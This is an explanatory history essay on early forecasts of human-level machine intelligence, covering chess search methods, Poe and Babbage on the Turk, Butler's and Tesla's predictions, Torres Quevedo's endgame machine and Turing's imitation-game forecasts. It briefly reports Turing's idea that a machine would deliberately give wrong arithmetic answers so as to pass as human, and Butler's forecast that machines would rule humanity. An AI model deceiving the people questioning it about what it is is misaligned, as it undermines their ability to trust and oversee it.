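# Early forecasts of human-level machine intelligence, and what success at games did and did not show

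## Game playing, general intelligence and what makes a forecast testable

From the 1830s to the 1970s, scientists, engineers and other writers predicted when machines would match human intelligence or start to act on their own, and many used chess or checkers as the test case. Chess was a natural choice because its rules are exact and nobody disputes who has won. The mathematician Claude Shannon added in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that most people believed skilful play required thinking.

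In 1997 a computer beat the world champion at chess, which many people regarded as a high form of reasoning. No machine at that time could do a clerk's job, which involved tasks like taking a telephone message, finding a misfiled invoice, or seeing that a form made no sense and asking a colleague about it. Most adults learn such work in a few weeks. The way a chess program picks its moves explains much of this difference.

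### How a program chooses a move

From any chess position, each legal move leads to a new position, each reply leads to another, and so on until somebody wins or the game is drawn. These positions, arranged by the moves that lead to them, form the game tree. A machine that had the whole tree could play perfectly by working backwards from the finished games, marking every position as a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Shannon joked that if two players had unlimited intellects, one of them would look at the pieces and immediately resign or offer a draw.

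Chess has far too many possible continuations for a machine to search them all. Shannon estimated about 10^120 from the opening position, and a machine that examined one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

A practical program therefore looks a few moves ahead, stops, and estimates who stands better. The estimate comes from an evaluation function, a formula that gives a position a numerical score without playing the game to its end. Shannon offered one as an illustration. It counts each feature of the position for both sides, multiplies the difference by a weight, and adds up the results:

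score = sum, over all features, of weight × (White's count − Black's count)

A queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, and a pawn 1. Each legal move a side has adds 0.1 to its score, and each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts 0.5. The king is worth 200, more than everything else put together, so checkmate outweighs any other gain. If White is a knight ahead and two pawns behind, with one more isolated pawn than Black and five more legal moves, the score is 3 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +1, a slight edge for White.

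The program uses the scores to choose a move by minimax, which means picking the move that is best if the opponent always gives the best reply. In the tree below, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The nine scores are invented, but they produce the same three minimum values as a diagram in Shannon's paper.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score after Black's best reply |
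|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +4, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +9, +2 | −7 |
| C | +3, −6, +5 | −6 |

The highest score in the table, +9, is under move B, but Black wants low scores and will answer B with the reply worth −7. Black's best replies to the three moves leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so the program plays A. To search deeper, it repeats this step at each level, taking the lowest score where Black is to move and the highest where White is. Once it has found that A guarantees +1, it can stop examining B when it finds the −7, because no other reply could make B the better choice. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta pruning.

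*Giraffe* (2015) traces minimax to John von Neumann, who in 1928 considered games small enough to search completely, and credits a 1948 version with the first known use of a score where the search stops. Scoring unfinished games made the method usable for chess, but it also made its results depend on estimates. Shannon warned that his formula works only in quiet positions. If the search stops halfway through an exchange of queens, the program will count one side as a queen ahead even though the other is about to recapture.

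Looking further ahead makes the guess matter less, but the number of positions to examine rises steeply. If every position offers w moves and the program looks d single moves ahead, it reaches w^d final positions. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives averages of about 35 legal moves in chess and 250 in the board game Go. Four single moves, two by each side, then produce 35^4, or about 1.5 million, lines in chess and 250^4, or about 3.9 billion, in Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the Go average at around 200, which lowers the Go figure to 1.6 billion. Go programs also had a worse way of judging positions than chess programs, because nobody had found a formula for Go that was both fast and good.

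Speed adds less search depth than one might expect. *Research Re* (2024) describes a chess machine that scores a million positions a second and has two hours for 40 moves. That allows three minutes a move, or 180 million positions. Searching five single moves deep requires scoring about 53 million positions, and searching six deep requires 1.8 billion. Without shortcuts, the machine can therefore complete the five-move search but only about a tenth of the six-move search.

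Programmers had two ways to respond. Brute-force search, which Shannon called type A, examines every legal move to a set depth. Selective search, his type B, examines only the moves that some rule picks out as promising. Such a rule is called a heuristic, and it shortens the search without guaranteeing the best answer. Shannon favoured selective search, partly because people play that way. He cited an experiment in which the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud, and one of them chose a move after considering 44 positions. But a heuristic can discard a good move that looks bad, such as a queen sacrifice that wins by force. Lecture notes from UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) describe the choice between the two methods as still in dispute.

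The program's knowledge consists of the rules of chess, a list of piece values and some advice about which moves to examine, none of which would help with an unrelated task such as filing invoices.

### Narrow, general and autonomous

A narrow program performs only one task, such as chess. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), a practical sign of narrowness is that somebody usually has to reprogram the system when the task changes slightly. Shannon's paper gives an example in which chess has one extra rule, that a player may pass. A person needs one sentence of explanation, and may notice that White can now always get at least a draw, because if White has no winning first move, White can pass and leave Black facing the same position in mirror image. A chess program of the kind Shannon described would keep playing ordinary chess until a programmer changed its list of legal moves, and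 it would never find the argument about passing.

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform the wide range of intellectual tasks that people can. This description fits many different standards, and forecasters have used most of them. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that such definitions don't specify whether the machine must match the best human, an average one or a randomly chosen one, or whether it must do so at all tasks, most or some. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the mental abilities of a well-educated individual, and excludes both physical skill and the pooled expertise of a whole economy.

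Doing a clerk's job is a separate standard. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes. To pass it, programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), Nilsson showed students a sample of 22 such jobs, including receptionist, library assistant, proofreader and dishwasher, and asked whether machines could do them. Outsiders can at least count jobs. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a firm may replace a worker because a machine is cheaper, even if the machine doesn't match the worker's mind, and that some human abilities have no labour market.

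The choice of bar can move a forecast by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Even a shared label is no guarantee of a shared bar. Their summary defines high-level machine intelligence as machines outperforming humans at every task, while their second chapter has it as carrying out most professions at least as well as a typical human. (Language models drafted most of the text and the researchers checked it, which may have something to do with the mismatch.)

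Autonomy means that a machine acts without step-by-step human direction, including in ways its makers did not foresee. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) treats autonomy, generality and competence as three separate properties that a system can have in any combination, so a machine may be very capable but narrow, or general but dependent on constant supervision. Autonomy is awkward to measure, and a chess program can rate differently under different definitions. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) defines autonomy as the ability to carry out long sequences of actions in complex environments without needing human supervision, which a program that plays a whole game unaided partly meets. The same program is at the lowest level of the scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) because it performs only a single task. That scale combines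 independence with breadth. It is better to separate the two when reading old predictions, because a forecast that machines will act on their own can come true of a machine that does only one thing.

### Three claims about games

People who took games as the test case for machine intelligence could mean any of three things by it.

The sufficiency claim is that a machine that can play the game at the highest level must be generally intelligent. Someone who believes this about chess expects the first machine champion to be able to learn bookkeeping too.

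The transfer claim is that methods developed on games will work on other problems. Shannon hoped that a solution for chess would act "as a wedge" for more important questions, including routing telephone calls and translating between languages. If a rule for skipping hopeless chess moves also helps an engineer skip hopeless routes through a telephone network, the claim holds in that case.

The indicator claim is that progress at games shows how near general intelligence is. A person relies on this claim if they see programs improve from beginner to master and conclude that machines are most of the way to matching the human mind.

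Any one of the claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose chess programs improve for decades through tricks that are useless elsewhere, and stall just below the champion's level. Then somebody builds a general mind by an unrelated method, such as copying the brain, and it learns chess and wins the title. If only a general mind could have won it, sufficiency is true. Transfer is false because the tricks did not help build the general mind, and the indicator claim is false because the programs' progress to near-champion strength was no guide to when the general mind would arrive.

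The transfer claim alone would be true if search methods from chess worked very well for routing telephone calls, but the champion program could only play chess and its rating had no relation to progress on anything broader. The indicator claim alone would be true if faster computers drove both chess strength and general intelligence, with general intelligence always lagging by 30 years. Even if the champion program were narrow and its methods had no other use, chess ratings would then be an excellent guide to when general intelligence would advance, much as a falling barometer is a sign of rain without causing it.

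A single champion machine that can do nothing else refutes the claim that mastering its game is sufficient for general intelligence, and Deep Blue, which won at chess in 1997, was such a machine. Its victory was much weaker evidence against the other two claims. Whether game-playing methods transfer to other problems depends on what engineers later manage to do with them. Testing whether a chess victory is an indicator of coming general intelligence requires at least the dates when each was achieved, and in 1997 people knew only the first.

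### What a testable forecast contains

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, examined past forecasts that looked ten years or more ahead to see how accurate they had been. He could learn little, because forecasters had often worded their predictions too loosely to judge, and the information needed to check even a precise one could be hard to find.

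A testable forecast names an event, a date and a probability, and states any conditions. The event needs a resolution criterion, an observable outcome that would show whether the forecast was right. An invented forecast from 1960, "Within a generation, machines will rival the human mind," is too vague to test. A generation might be 20 years or 35. The forecaster does not name the tasks, or the people whose minds the machines are to rival, and "will" could express near certainty or only enthusiasm. The wording would have allowed an admirer in 1997 to point to the chess champion's defeat and call the forecast roughly right, and a critic to point to the clerk and call it wrong.

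By comparison, another invented forecast from the same year reads: "If a reigning world chess champion plays a match of at least six games against a computer by 31 December 1985, under tournament time limits, there is a 70 per cent chance that the computer wins the first such match." Anyone with a newspaper archive can settle this one. If no champion agrees to play, the forecast is void and should not count as a miss.

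A forecast that gives a probability can be scored. One common method subtracts the probability from 1 if the event happened, or from 0 if it did not, and squares the result, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the computer wins and 0.49 if it loses, while a person who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25 each time. One loss would not discredit the forecaster, since events given a 70 per cent chance should fail to happen three times in ten, and it takes many forecasts to tell good judgement from luck.

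Sarma and colleagues observe, however, that forecasting websites must set concrete criteria for "reaching AGI", and that these criteria narrow the target and make it easier to hit, which probably pulls the predicted dates earlier. The invented chess forecast has this weakness in an extreme form. It specifies a chess match exactly, but it bears on general intelligence only if the reader already accepts the sufficiency claim or the indicator claim. A forecaster who cared about the clerk would need a criterion for the clerk, such as that a machine given the same month of training as a new employee does a library assistant's job for a year, and that the library would keep it on. That is much harder to check than the result of a chess match.

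## Chess automata and predictions of self-acting machines, 1836 to 1914

More than a century before Shannon's paper, audiences in Europe and America paid to watch what looked like a machine beating people at chess. Wolfgang von Kempelen, a courtier of Empress Maria Theresa of Austria, built the machine, called the Turk, in 1769. It was a figure in Turkish dress seated at a large box with a chess player hidden inside. The player followed the game from underneath by watching pointers that responded to magnets in the pieces, and moved the figure's arm through a linkage (Pollin, 1997, *April 1836 (Notes)*). The showman Johann Maelzel bought the Turk after Kempelen died in 1804 and took it to the United States in 1826.

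### Poe's argument that no machine could play

The writer Edgar Allan Poe saw the Turk in Richmond, Virginia, in the winter of 1835–36, and published "Maelzel's Chess-Player" in the *Southern Literary Messenger* that April. The essay, which Pollin (1997), in *April 1836 (Texts)*, reprints, contains two arguments about what a machine could do. The first goes like this:

1. In a calculation, the data fix the first step, that step fixes the next, and so on to the answer.
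2. An inventor can therefore build a mechanism that carries the calculation out, as the English mathematician Charles Babbage had done.
3. In chess, "No one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other." Different spectators would advise different moves, and the choice depends on the players' judgment.
4. Even if a machine's own moves followed a fixed course, the opponent's free choices would interrupt it.

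Poe concluded that the Turk's operations were "regulated by mind, and by nothing else", and claimed that one could prove this mathematically. (He hedged a little, allowing that if the Turk did turn out to be a pure machine, it would be the most wonderful invention in history.)

Poe's argument fails at the step about chess moves. He was right that the rules of chess leave a player many legal moves, but a builder can add a rule for choosing among them, such as minimax with a way of breaking ties. Exactly one move then follows from each position, just as one total follows from a column of figures. Two spectators who give different advice may be using different rules, and a builder could mechanise either.

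Poe's argument fails even if the opponent chooses moves freely, because a chess machine needs no fixed plan for the whole game. It can apply its rule to the new position after each reply. Poe may have missed this because of the machine he had in mind, which History of Information identifies as Babbage's Difference Engine No. 1. That machine only computed short mathematical tables, a task with no opponent.

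Poe's other argument was that the Turk sometimes lost, whereas a pure machine "would always win". He reasoned that once someone had found the principle for making a machine play a game, extending it to win one game, and then all games, would be no harder "as regards the principle". An inventor who had come that far, he thought, would surely have built a machine that always won.

The word "principle" is the problem here. Working backwards through all of Shannon's 10^120 continuations is infeasible, and a machine that looks only a few moves ahead uses the same principle but loses to anyone who looks further ahead. Even perfect play might not always win, because two perfect machines would draw every game if chess is a draw with best play on both sides.

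Poe was still right that a man was hidden in the box, as were many people before him. Two boys in Baltimore saw the operator, Schlumberger, climb out after a show in 1827, and a local newspaper printed their story. Pollin finds that Poe took most of his case from a book by the physicist David Brewster. One of Poe's few original observations was better evidence than either of his arguments. He noticed that the figure rolled its eyes and shook its head only when the next move was easy, presumably because the operator had no attention to spare for the levers when the move was hard.

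### Babbage's procedure for any game of skill

Babbage also knew the Turk and reportedly lost a game to it in 1819, according to Communications of the ACM. He took the opposite view to Poe's in his 1864 memoir *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher*, in the chapter "The Author's Further Contributions to Human Knowledge" (Standard Ebooks edition). He had asked people of every class and age whether games of skill required human reason. Nearly all said yes, and some reasoned that otherwise an automaton could play them. A few who knew mathematics accepted that a machine might play them in theory, but said nobody could build one because even simple games had "myriads of combinations".

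Babbage claimed to have demonstrated that "every game of skill is susceptible of being played by an automaton". He reasoned that if an automaton can find the right move in any position, it can also find the right move in whatever position the opponent's reply produces. The problem is therefore only to find the best move in the current position. This answers Poe's point about the opponent's will, although Babbage doesn't mention Poe.

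To find the move, the automaton works through a series of questions:

1. Do the rules allow this position?
2. Has the automaton already lost?
3. Has it already won?
4. Can it win at the next move? If so, it makes that move.
5. If not, could the opponent win if it were his turn?
6. If so, the automaton prevents this if it can.
7. If not, is there a move that would give the automaton two different ways of winning at its following turn?

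If none of these settles the matter, the automaton must look three or more moves ahead.

Babbage worked out the details for noughts and crosses, which he called "tit-tat-to". Suppose the automaton has crosses in the top-left corner and the centre, and the opponent has noughts in the top-middle and bottom-right squares. Neither side can complete a line on its next move, so the automaton reaches question 7. A cross in the middle of the left-hand column would threaten to complete both that column and the middle row, and the opponent could block only one of them. A cross in the bottom-left corner would also make two threats, along the left-hand column and a diagonal.

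Ties like this gave Babbage a new difficulty, because a machine with no reason to prefer either move would attempt both. He proposed that the automaton count the games it had won. It would play the first move if the number was even and the second if it was odd. With three equally good moves, it would divide the number by three and use the remainder to choose. He thought a spectator might watch for a long time before discovering the principle. Poe took it as a sign of judgment that nobody could say which move must come next, but a counter could produce the same effect.

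Babbage also thought he had answered the mathematicians. Allowing 100 moves a side for the longest game of chess, he calculated that his Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that he designed but never completed, could represent far more combinations than chess required. This doesn't answer their objection, because a machine that can represent any position may still lack the time to search what follows from it. Nearly all the work in Babbage's procedure is in the instruction to look three or more moves ahead, and it has no evaluation function to let it stop early. Two players can fill the nine squares of noughts and crosses in at most 362,880 orders, which is tiny compared with Shannon's figure for chess. Babbage was right that a rule for perfect play exists, but no machine could carry it out in full for chess, as the mathematicians had said.

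Babbage gave no date for a game-playing automaton. The closest he came was a guess that half a century would probably pass before anyone attempted an Analytical Engine without the materials he was leaving behind. For a while he considered exhibiting noughts-and-crosses machines, with a crowing cock and a bleating lamb, to pay for the Engine. He gave up the plan after realising how much of his time it would take and learning that the most profitable show in years had been that of General Tom Thumb, a dwarf.

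In his memoir, Babbage treats games as a late test of principles he had developed for calculation. Pizelo, however, argues in *Games Built the Computer* that Babbage studied games of skill for nearly a decade before he first wrote on computation in the 1820s, and that games then served as models for the Analytical Engine. If so, the transfer claim has an early success, because ideas from games contributed to computing before any machine could play.

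### Butler and Tesla on machines that act for themselves

Unlike Poe and Babbage, Samuel Butler predicted what machines would do to human beings. Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, made the prediction in a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863. He titled it "Darwin among the Machines" and signed it "Cellarius".

Butler applied Charles Darwin's account of evolution, then less than four years in print, to machinery. Machines had developed from levers and wedges much faster than animals had evolved. People kept improving them and giving them more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expected this self-regulation to do for machines what intellect had done for humans. Machines already helped to make other machines, and more and more people spent their lives tending them. He predicted that machines would come to rule the world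 and that humans would be to them what horses and dogs are to humans. He called this outcome certain but gave no specific date, writing only that "in the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race."

Butler gave no criterion for "supremacy" either. He urged people to destroy every machine and said that if they found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. On that reading, his forecast had already come true when he made it. His comparison with evolution also has a gap, because people choose which machines to keep and copy, mostly those that serve them. Butler's answer was that people who can't live without their machines must go on serving them. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this. In 1865 he argued in the same newspaper that machines were extensions of the human body. He returned to the evolving machines in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Alan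 Turing later cited when he discussed machines taking control.

In 1898 the inventor Nikola Tesla demonstrated a boat that he steered by radio. In "The Problem of Increasing Human Energy", published in the *Century Magazine* in June 1900, he wrote that such machines had a "borrowed mind", that of the distant operator. He predicted an automaton with its "own mind", by which he meant that, left to itself, it would respond to its surroundings as if it had intelligence. It would follow orders given long in advance, distinguish what it ought to do from what it ought not, and record experiences that changed its later behaviour.

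Tesla argued mainly from his belief that his own thoughts and actions were only responses to outside stimuli. He saw no reason why a machine with suitable sense organs and moving parts should not behave in the same way. This makes such a machine conceivable, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to build. Tesla said that he already had a plan, but he described no working design and gave no date. An observer could at least check for the abilities he listed, unlike Butler's "supremacy". He was forecasting autonomy rather than general intelligence.

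### Torres Quevedo's chess player and "discernment"

The Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo also moved from radio control to automata. From 1902 he developed the telekino, a device for steering boats and other craft by wireless, and he later wrote that this work had led to the change (González de Posada and González Redondo, 2005, *Leonardo Torres Quevedo (1852-1936)*). He then built a chess machine with nobody inside. *The Chess Player* (Google Arts & Culture) dates its construction to 1912, and *En torno al «Astra-Torres XIV», el «autómata ajedrecista» y los Ensayos* (González de Posada and González Redondo, 2013) dates its first public showing to 16 June 1913.

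The machine played only one ending, with a white king and rook against a black king that a person moved. White can always force a win in this ending. According to IEEE Computer Society's *Leonardo Torres y Quevedo*, the machine sensed the pieces electrically and moved its own with a mechanical arm. Its circuits sorted each position into one of six cases, each of which dictated a move, so the machine did no searching. Luke McShane in *The Spectator* and the Chessprogramming wiki both describe parts of the scheme, which treated the three left-hand files (a to c) and the three right-hand files (f to h) as separate zones.

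| Position of the black king | The machine's move |
|---|---|
| In the same zone as the rook | Rook crosses to the opposite side of the board |
| Not in the rook's zone, and more than one rank (row) below the rook | Rook moves down one rank |
| Not in the rook's zone, one rank below the rook, and more than two ranks below the white king | White king moves down one rank |
| As above, but two ranks below the white king and an odd number of files away | Rook moves one square sideways |
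| The same, but an even number of files away | White king moves one square towards the black king |
| The same, but on the white king's file | Rook moves down one rank, giving check |

The white king started on a8 and the rook on b7. If the black king is on d4, it is three ranks below the rook, so the rook moves down to b6. If the black king then moves to c5, it attacks the rook and enters the rook's zone, so the rook crosses to h6, where it is safe and still stops the king from moving up the board. The machine's circuits registered only that the two pieces were in the same zone, though a spectator might think it had seen the danger.

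Torres Quevedo's machine could not play a full game, take the black side or handle any piece outside its one ending, and it often took longer to win than it needed to. The Chessprogramming wiki cites the chess writer David Levy for the claim that it could win in under 50 moves against any defence. Other accounts dispute this. The limit matters because a player may claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Still, the machine answered an opponent's free choices with no mind directing it, which Poe had thought impossible. It also always won, as Poe expected of a true machine, because Torres Quevedo had picked an ending in which White can force a win and which is simple enough for six rules to cover.

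Torres y Quevedo's essay *Ensayos sobre Automática* came out in January 1914, in a journal volume for 1913, so writers cite both years. González de Posada and González Redondo point out that it never mentions the chess player, so it should not be quoted as his commentary on that machine. In the essay he distinguished clockwork figures, which perform "certain acts, always the same ones" (Torres y Quevedo, 1982, *Essays on Automatics*, English translation), from automata that could replace a person at work. Such automata would need senses such as thermometers and compasses, limbs, a source of energy and, above all, discernment.

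Torres Quevedo used the word "discernment" to mean something narrower than judgment. *El autómata con discernimiento de Torres Quevedo* (Garrido, 2003) quotes a passage in which he says that an automaton has discernment if it can order the right operation at each moment, taking account of the impressions it is receiving and sometimes of earlier ones. He argued that, in theory, an engineer can always build an automaton whose every act depends on its circumstances, according to rules that the engineer chooses during construction. He was opposing the common belief that machines would never perform operations that required mental faculties, but he did not predict when they would.

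Torres Quevedo took the idea furthest in a reply to the philosopher René Descartes, who had accepted that an automaton might speak but not that it might speak reasonably. He imagined a machine with thousands or millions of switches, each with a position for every letter and sign. Setting the switches would spell out a question. Each possible question would trigger its own electromagnet, which would start a phonograph with the answer recorded on it. Descartes had supposed that the automaton would need to reason for itself, but in this design the builder would have done the reasoning beforehand.

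Torres Quevedo admitted that this would not be simple, but thought it not much harder than building an artificial monkey good enough to fool naturalists. That was far too optimistic, because 30 signs can form about 7 × 10^73 strings of 50 characters. Even if only a minute fraction of them are sensible questions, nobody could record all the answers. The machine would also have no recording to play in reply to a question its builder had not foreseen.

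## Turing's forecasts and his move from chess to conversation, 1946 to 1952

Torres Quevedo's imaginary talking machine could answer only the questions its builder had foreseen. The English mathematician Alan Turing thought a machine could get past this limit by learning. In 1936 he had described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other calculating machine if given the right table of instructions. After the Second World War he designed an electronic computer on this principle for the National Physical Laboratory in London.

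### Chess as the feasible field

In his proposal for that computer, Turing asked, "Can the machine play chess?" Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, dates the proposal to February 1946, while Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, gives 1945. Gonçalves argues that chess remained Turing's chosen field for developing and testing machine intelligence until 1949.

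Turing explained this choice in "Intelligent Machinery", his 1948 report for the Laboratory. He compared several fields in which a machine might show intelligence and judged that learning languages "would be the most impressive, since it is the most human of these activities". But he thought language learning depended too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible. Chess needs neither, because players can send each other their moves in writing.

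Turing also had a theory that made chess a reasonable sample of thinking. Temtsin and Bartneck (2026) explain in *Turing's First Imitation Game* that he divided intelligence into discipline, which is following rules, and initiative, which he associated with search problems such as finding a number with a given property. He suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of search. A chess player has to obey the rules and also search for a good move. If Turing was right, search methods that worked for chess might work elsewhere, which is the transfer claim. He did not make the sufficiency claim about chess.

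The 1948 report ends with a chess version of what he later called the imitation game:

1. Someone devises a "paper machine", a set of written rules for choosing chess moves that a person can carry out by hand.
2. The experimenter finds three people. A and C are rather poor chess players. B operates the paper machine, and should be both a mathematician and a chess player so as to work fairly fast.
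3. The players sit in two rooms, with some arrangement for passing moves between them.
4. C plays a game against either A or the paper machine, and tries to tell which.

Turing wrote that C "may find it quite difficult" and that he had done a less tidy version of the experiment himself, but he gave no figures.

A simple explanation for Turing's choice of poor players is that he expected the paper machine to play only "a not very bad game", so C could easily have told it from a strong human player. Temtsin and Bartneck offer a more complicated explanation. They cite studies showing that weak players rely more on search and strong players more on recognising familiar positions. They argue that a poor player under the constraints of chess therefore resembles a machine, and that the game tests whether people can approximate machines as much as whether machines can approximate people.

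The experiment tested C's impression more than the machine's ability. Turing thought that whether people call something intelligent depends partly on their own state of mind and training. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) quotes Turing's example of two men watching the same object. One considers it intelligent, and the other does not because he has found out the rules of its behaviour. This is a problem for anyone who wants to impress people with a chess machine, since somebody always knows its rules.

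### The objection from specifiable rules

Turing moved to the University of Manchester later in 1948, and critics there raised a version of this problem. In a June 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt. That October and December, Jefferson, Turing, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi and others debated minds and machines at two seminars in the philosophy department.

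Polanyi objected that people can completely specify a machine but not a mind. On this view, playing chess shows only that a machine can follow rules, because people can write down the rules of chess and a machine can follow any rules that people can write down. Polanyi later wrote in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that a machine could play "a routine game of chess" automatically, and that the same was true of any art to the extent that its rules could be specified.

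This argument is flawed because chess has two sorts of rules, those that define legal moves and those for playing well. The first sort fit on a page, but in 1949 nobody could write down rules for playing as well as a master. The objection therefore did not show that master-level play would be easy to mechanise, or that a machine capable of it would be unimpressive. It also risks becoming impossible to refute, because if people decide after every success that the task must have needed only rules, no performance by a machine can ever count as evidence of intelligence.

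Gonçalves (2024) argues that the objection pushed Turing from chess to conversation. On his account, Turing saw his critics dismiss chess in October 1949 because its rules could be specified, and chose language partly as a concession to them, since the rules of good conversation are hard to specify.

In the minutes of 27 October 1949, which Copeland edited under the title *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Polanyi says that a machine is fully specifiable and a mind is not. Turing replies that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. Nobody in the minutes mentions chess, and Polanyi's remark about it comes from his 1958 book.

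Gonçalves's account could still be right. The minutes are a rough draft that begins partway through the discussion, and they cover only one of the two seminars, so someone could have brought up chess without it being recorded. The physicist Douglas Hartree, who had been arguing with Turing about computers since 1946, did make a similar objection later. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) describes a radio talk of May 1951 in which Hartree said that playing games such as chess would come very near to what people ordinarily call thinking, but that a programmer would still have to work out the steps. The talk came too late to influence Turing's 1950 paper. The dispute about rules is on record, but Gonçalves inferred that chess was dismissed in 1949.

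Other evidence for why Turing turned to conversation is stronger. Jefferson's lecture treated speech as the great difference between people and animals, and Turing marked a passage in his copy about Descartes's view that a parrot never uses words to express its own thoughts. Turing then quoted Jefferson at length in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which introduced the imitation game by name. Turing also had his own reasons. He had already ranked language as the most impressive field in 1948, and by 1950 he was less worried about sense organs, citing Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education is possible if teacher and pupil can communicate by some means. Jefferson's influence and these reasons would be enough to explain the change even if nobody at the seminars mentioned chess.

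Turing answered the argument about rules in the same paper. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every situation, such as a traffic light showing red and green at once, but he denied that this shows people are not machines. A person may lack a complete set of rules to consult and still obey laws of behaviour, such as squeaking when pinched. Failing to find such laws is weak evidence that there are none. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer an untried number.

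### The imitation game and the forecasts of 1950

In Turing's imitation game of 1950, an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He offered this in place of the question "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". In a later version in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, so the interrogator has to tell a machine from a man.

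The interrogator could ask about almost any subject, including chess. One of Turing's sample questions is a chess problem with a king and rook against a lone king, the same ending that Torres Quevedo's machine played. The witness finds checkmate after 15 seconds. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the witness takes about 30 seconds and gives 105,621, which is wrong by 100. Turing expected a machine to make such mistakes deliberately, since perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

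Turing's main forecast was that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

The forecast requires interrogators to be wrong in at least three games out of ten. Blind guessing would make them wrong about half the time, so the forecast allows them to do noticeably better than chance. This may be easier to meet than Turing's original standard, that interrogators be wrong as often as they are when a man imitates a woman. He gave no figure for how often that is.

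This forecast is far easier to test than anything Butler or Tesla had offered, because it includes an event, an approximate date, a threshold and a time limit for questioning. Turing didn't specify who counts as an average interrogator, how many interrogators a trial needs, or how confident he was. He also predicted only that such a program would be possible, so the forecast would not fail merely because nobody had tried to write one by 2000.

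Turing measured storage in binary digits, so 10^9 is 125 million bytes. The Manchester computer had a capacity of about 165,000 binary digits, roughly a six-thousandth of what he thought necessary. For comparison, he put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9. Estimates for the brain ran from 10^10 to 10^15, and he favoured the lower end. He thought that only a small fraction of the brain's storage was used for the higher kinds of thinking, and that most of it probably held visual impressions. He wrote that machines could have a capacity of 10^7 with the techniques of the day, that they probably did not need to be any faster, and that the main problem was to write the program.

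He estimated the work from his own output of about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he wrote, about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, provided that nothing went into the wastepaper basket. The sum is:

60 workers × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits = 1.095 × 10^9 digits

This matches the storage figure only if the workers take almost no days off. At 250 working days a year, sixty people would produce 7.5 × 10^8 digits, and it would take eighty people to reach 10^9. The match suggests that Turing was counting binary digits. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 times as much information, so if he had meant decimal digits, about eighteen people would have been enough. He also assumed, in effect, that the program would fill the whole store.

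Turing used the estimate of sixty programmers to argue that it would be faster to write a much simpler program, resembling a child's mind, and then educate it. The experimenter would try one child program, see how well it learned, change it and try again. The experimenter would teach it partly through rewards and punishments, but Turing thought these too slow on their own and wanted the machine to take instructions in some language as well. He had taught one such machine a few things, but considered his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

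Turing also forecast that by the end of the century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". The best way to check this would be a survey, because the forecast is about how people talk. At the start of his paper, Turing had called it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think, but that is a different question. A machine could do well at the imitation game without this forecast coming true, or the reverse.

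Neither forecast was about general intelligence. Turing gave no date for that, writing only that we may hope machines will eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields". He did not know where research should begin. Many people favoured an abstract activity such as chess, he wrote, while others might give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English. He thought researchers should try both, so he still considered chess a possible starting point even though conversation had replaced it as his test.

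### Machines in control, and "at least 100 years"

Turing repeated his forecast in bolder terms in a BBC radio talk in May 1951. Jones quotes him as saying that by the end of the century it would probably be possible to program a machine so that people would find it "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or the machine was answering their typed questions. The passage Jones quotes does not include the five-minute limit or the 70 per cent figure.

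Turing was less sure in private. In a letter to the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley from about June 1951, reproduced in Gonçalves (2024), he says that imitating a brain would probably take immensely more storage than anyone had, and possibly more than anyone ever would. Even with enough storage, he adds, people might never find the right program. He was writing about brains in general rather than five minutes of conversation, so he was not withdrawing his forecast, but he did express doubts that he left out of the public version.

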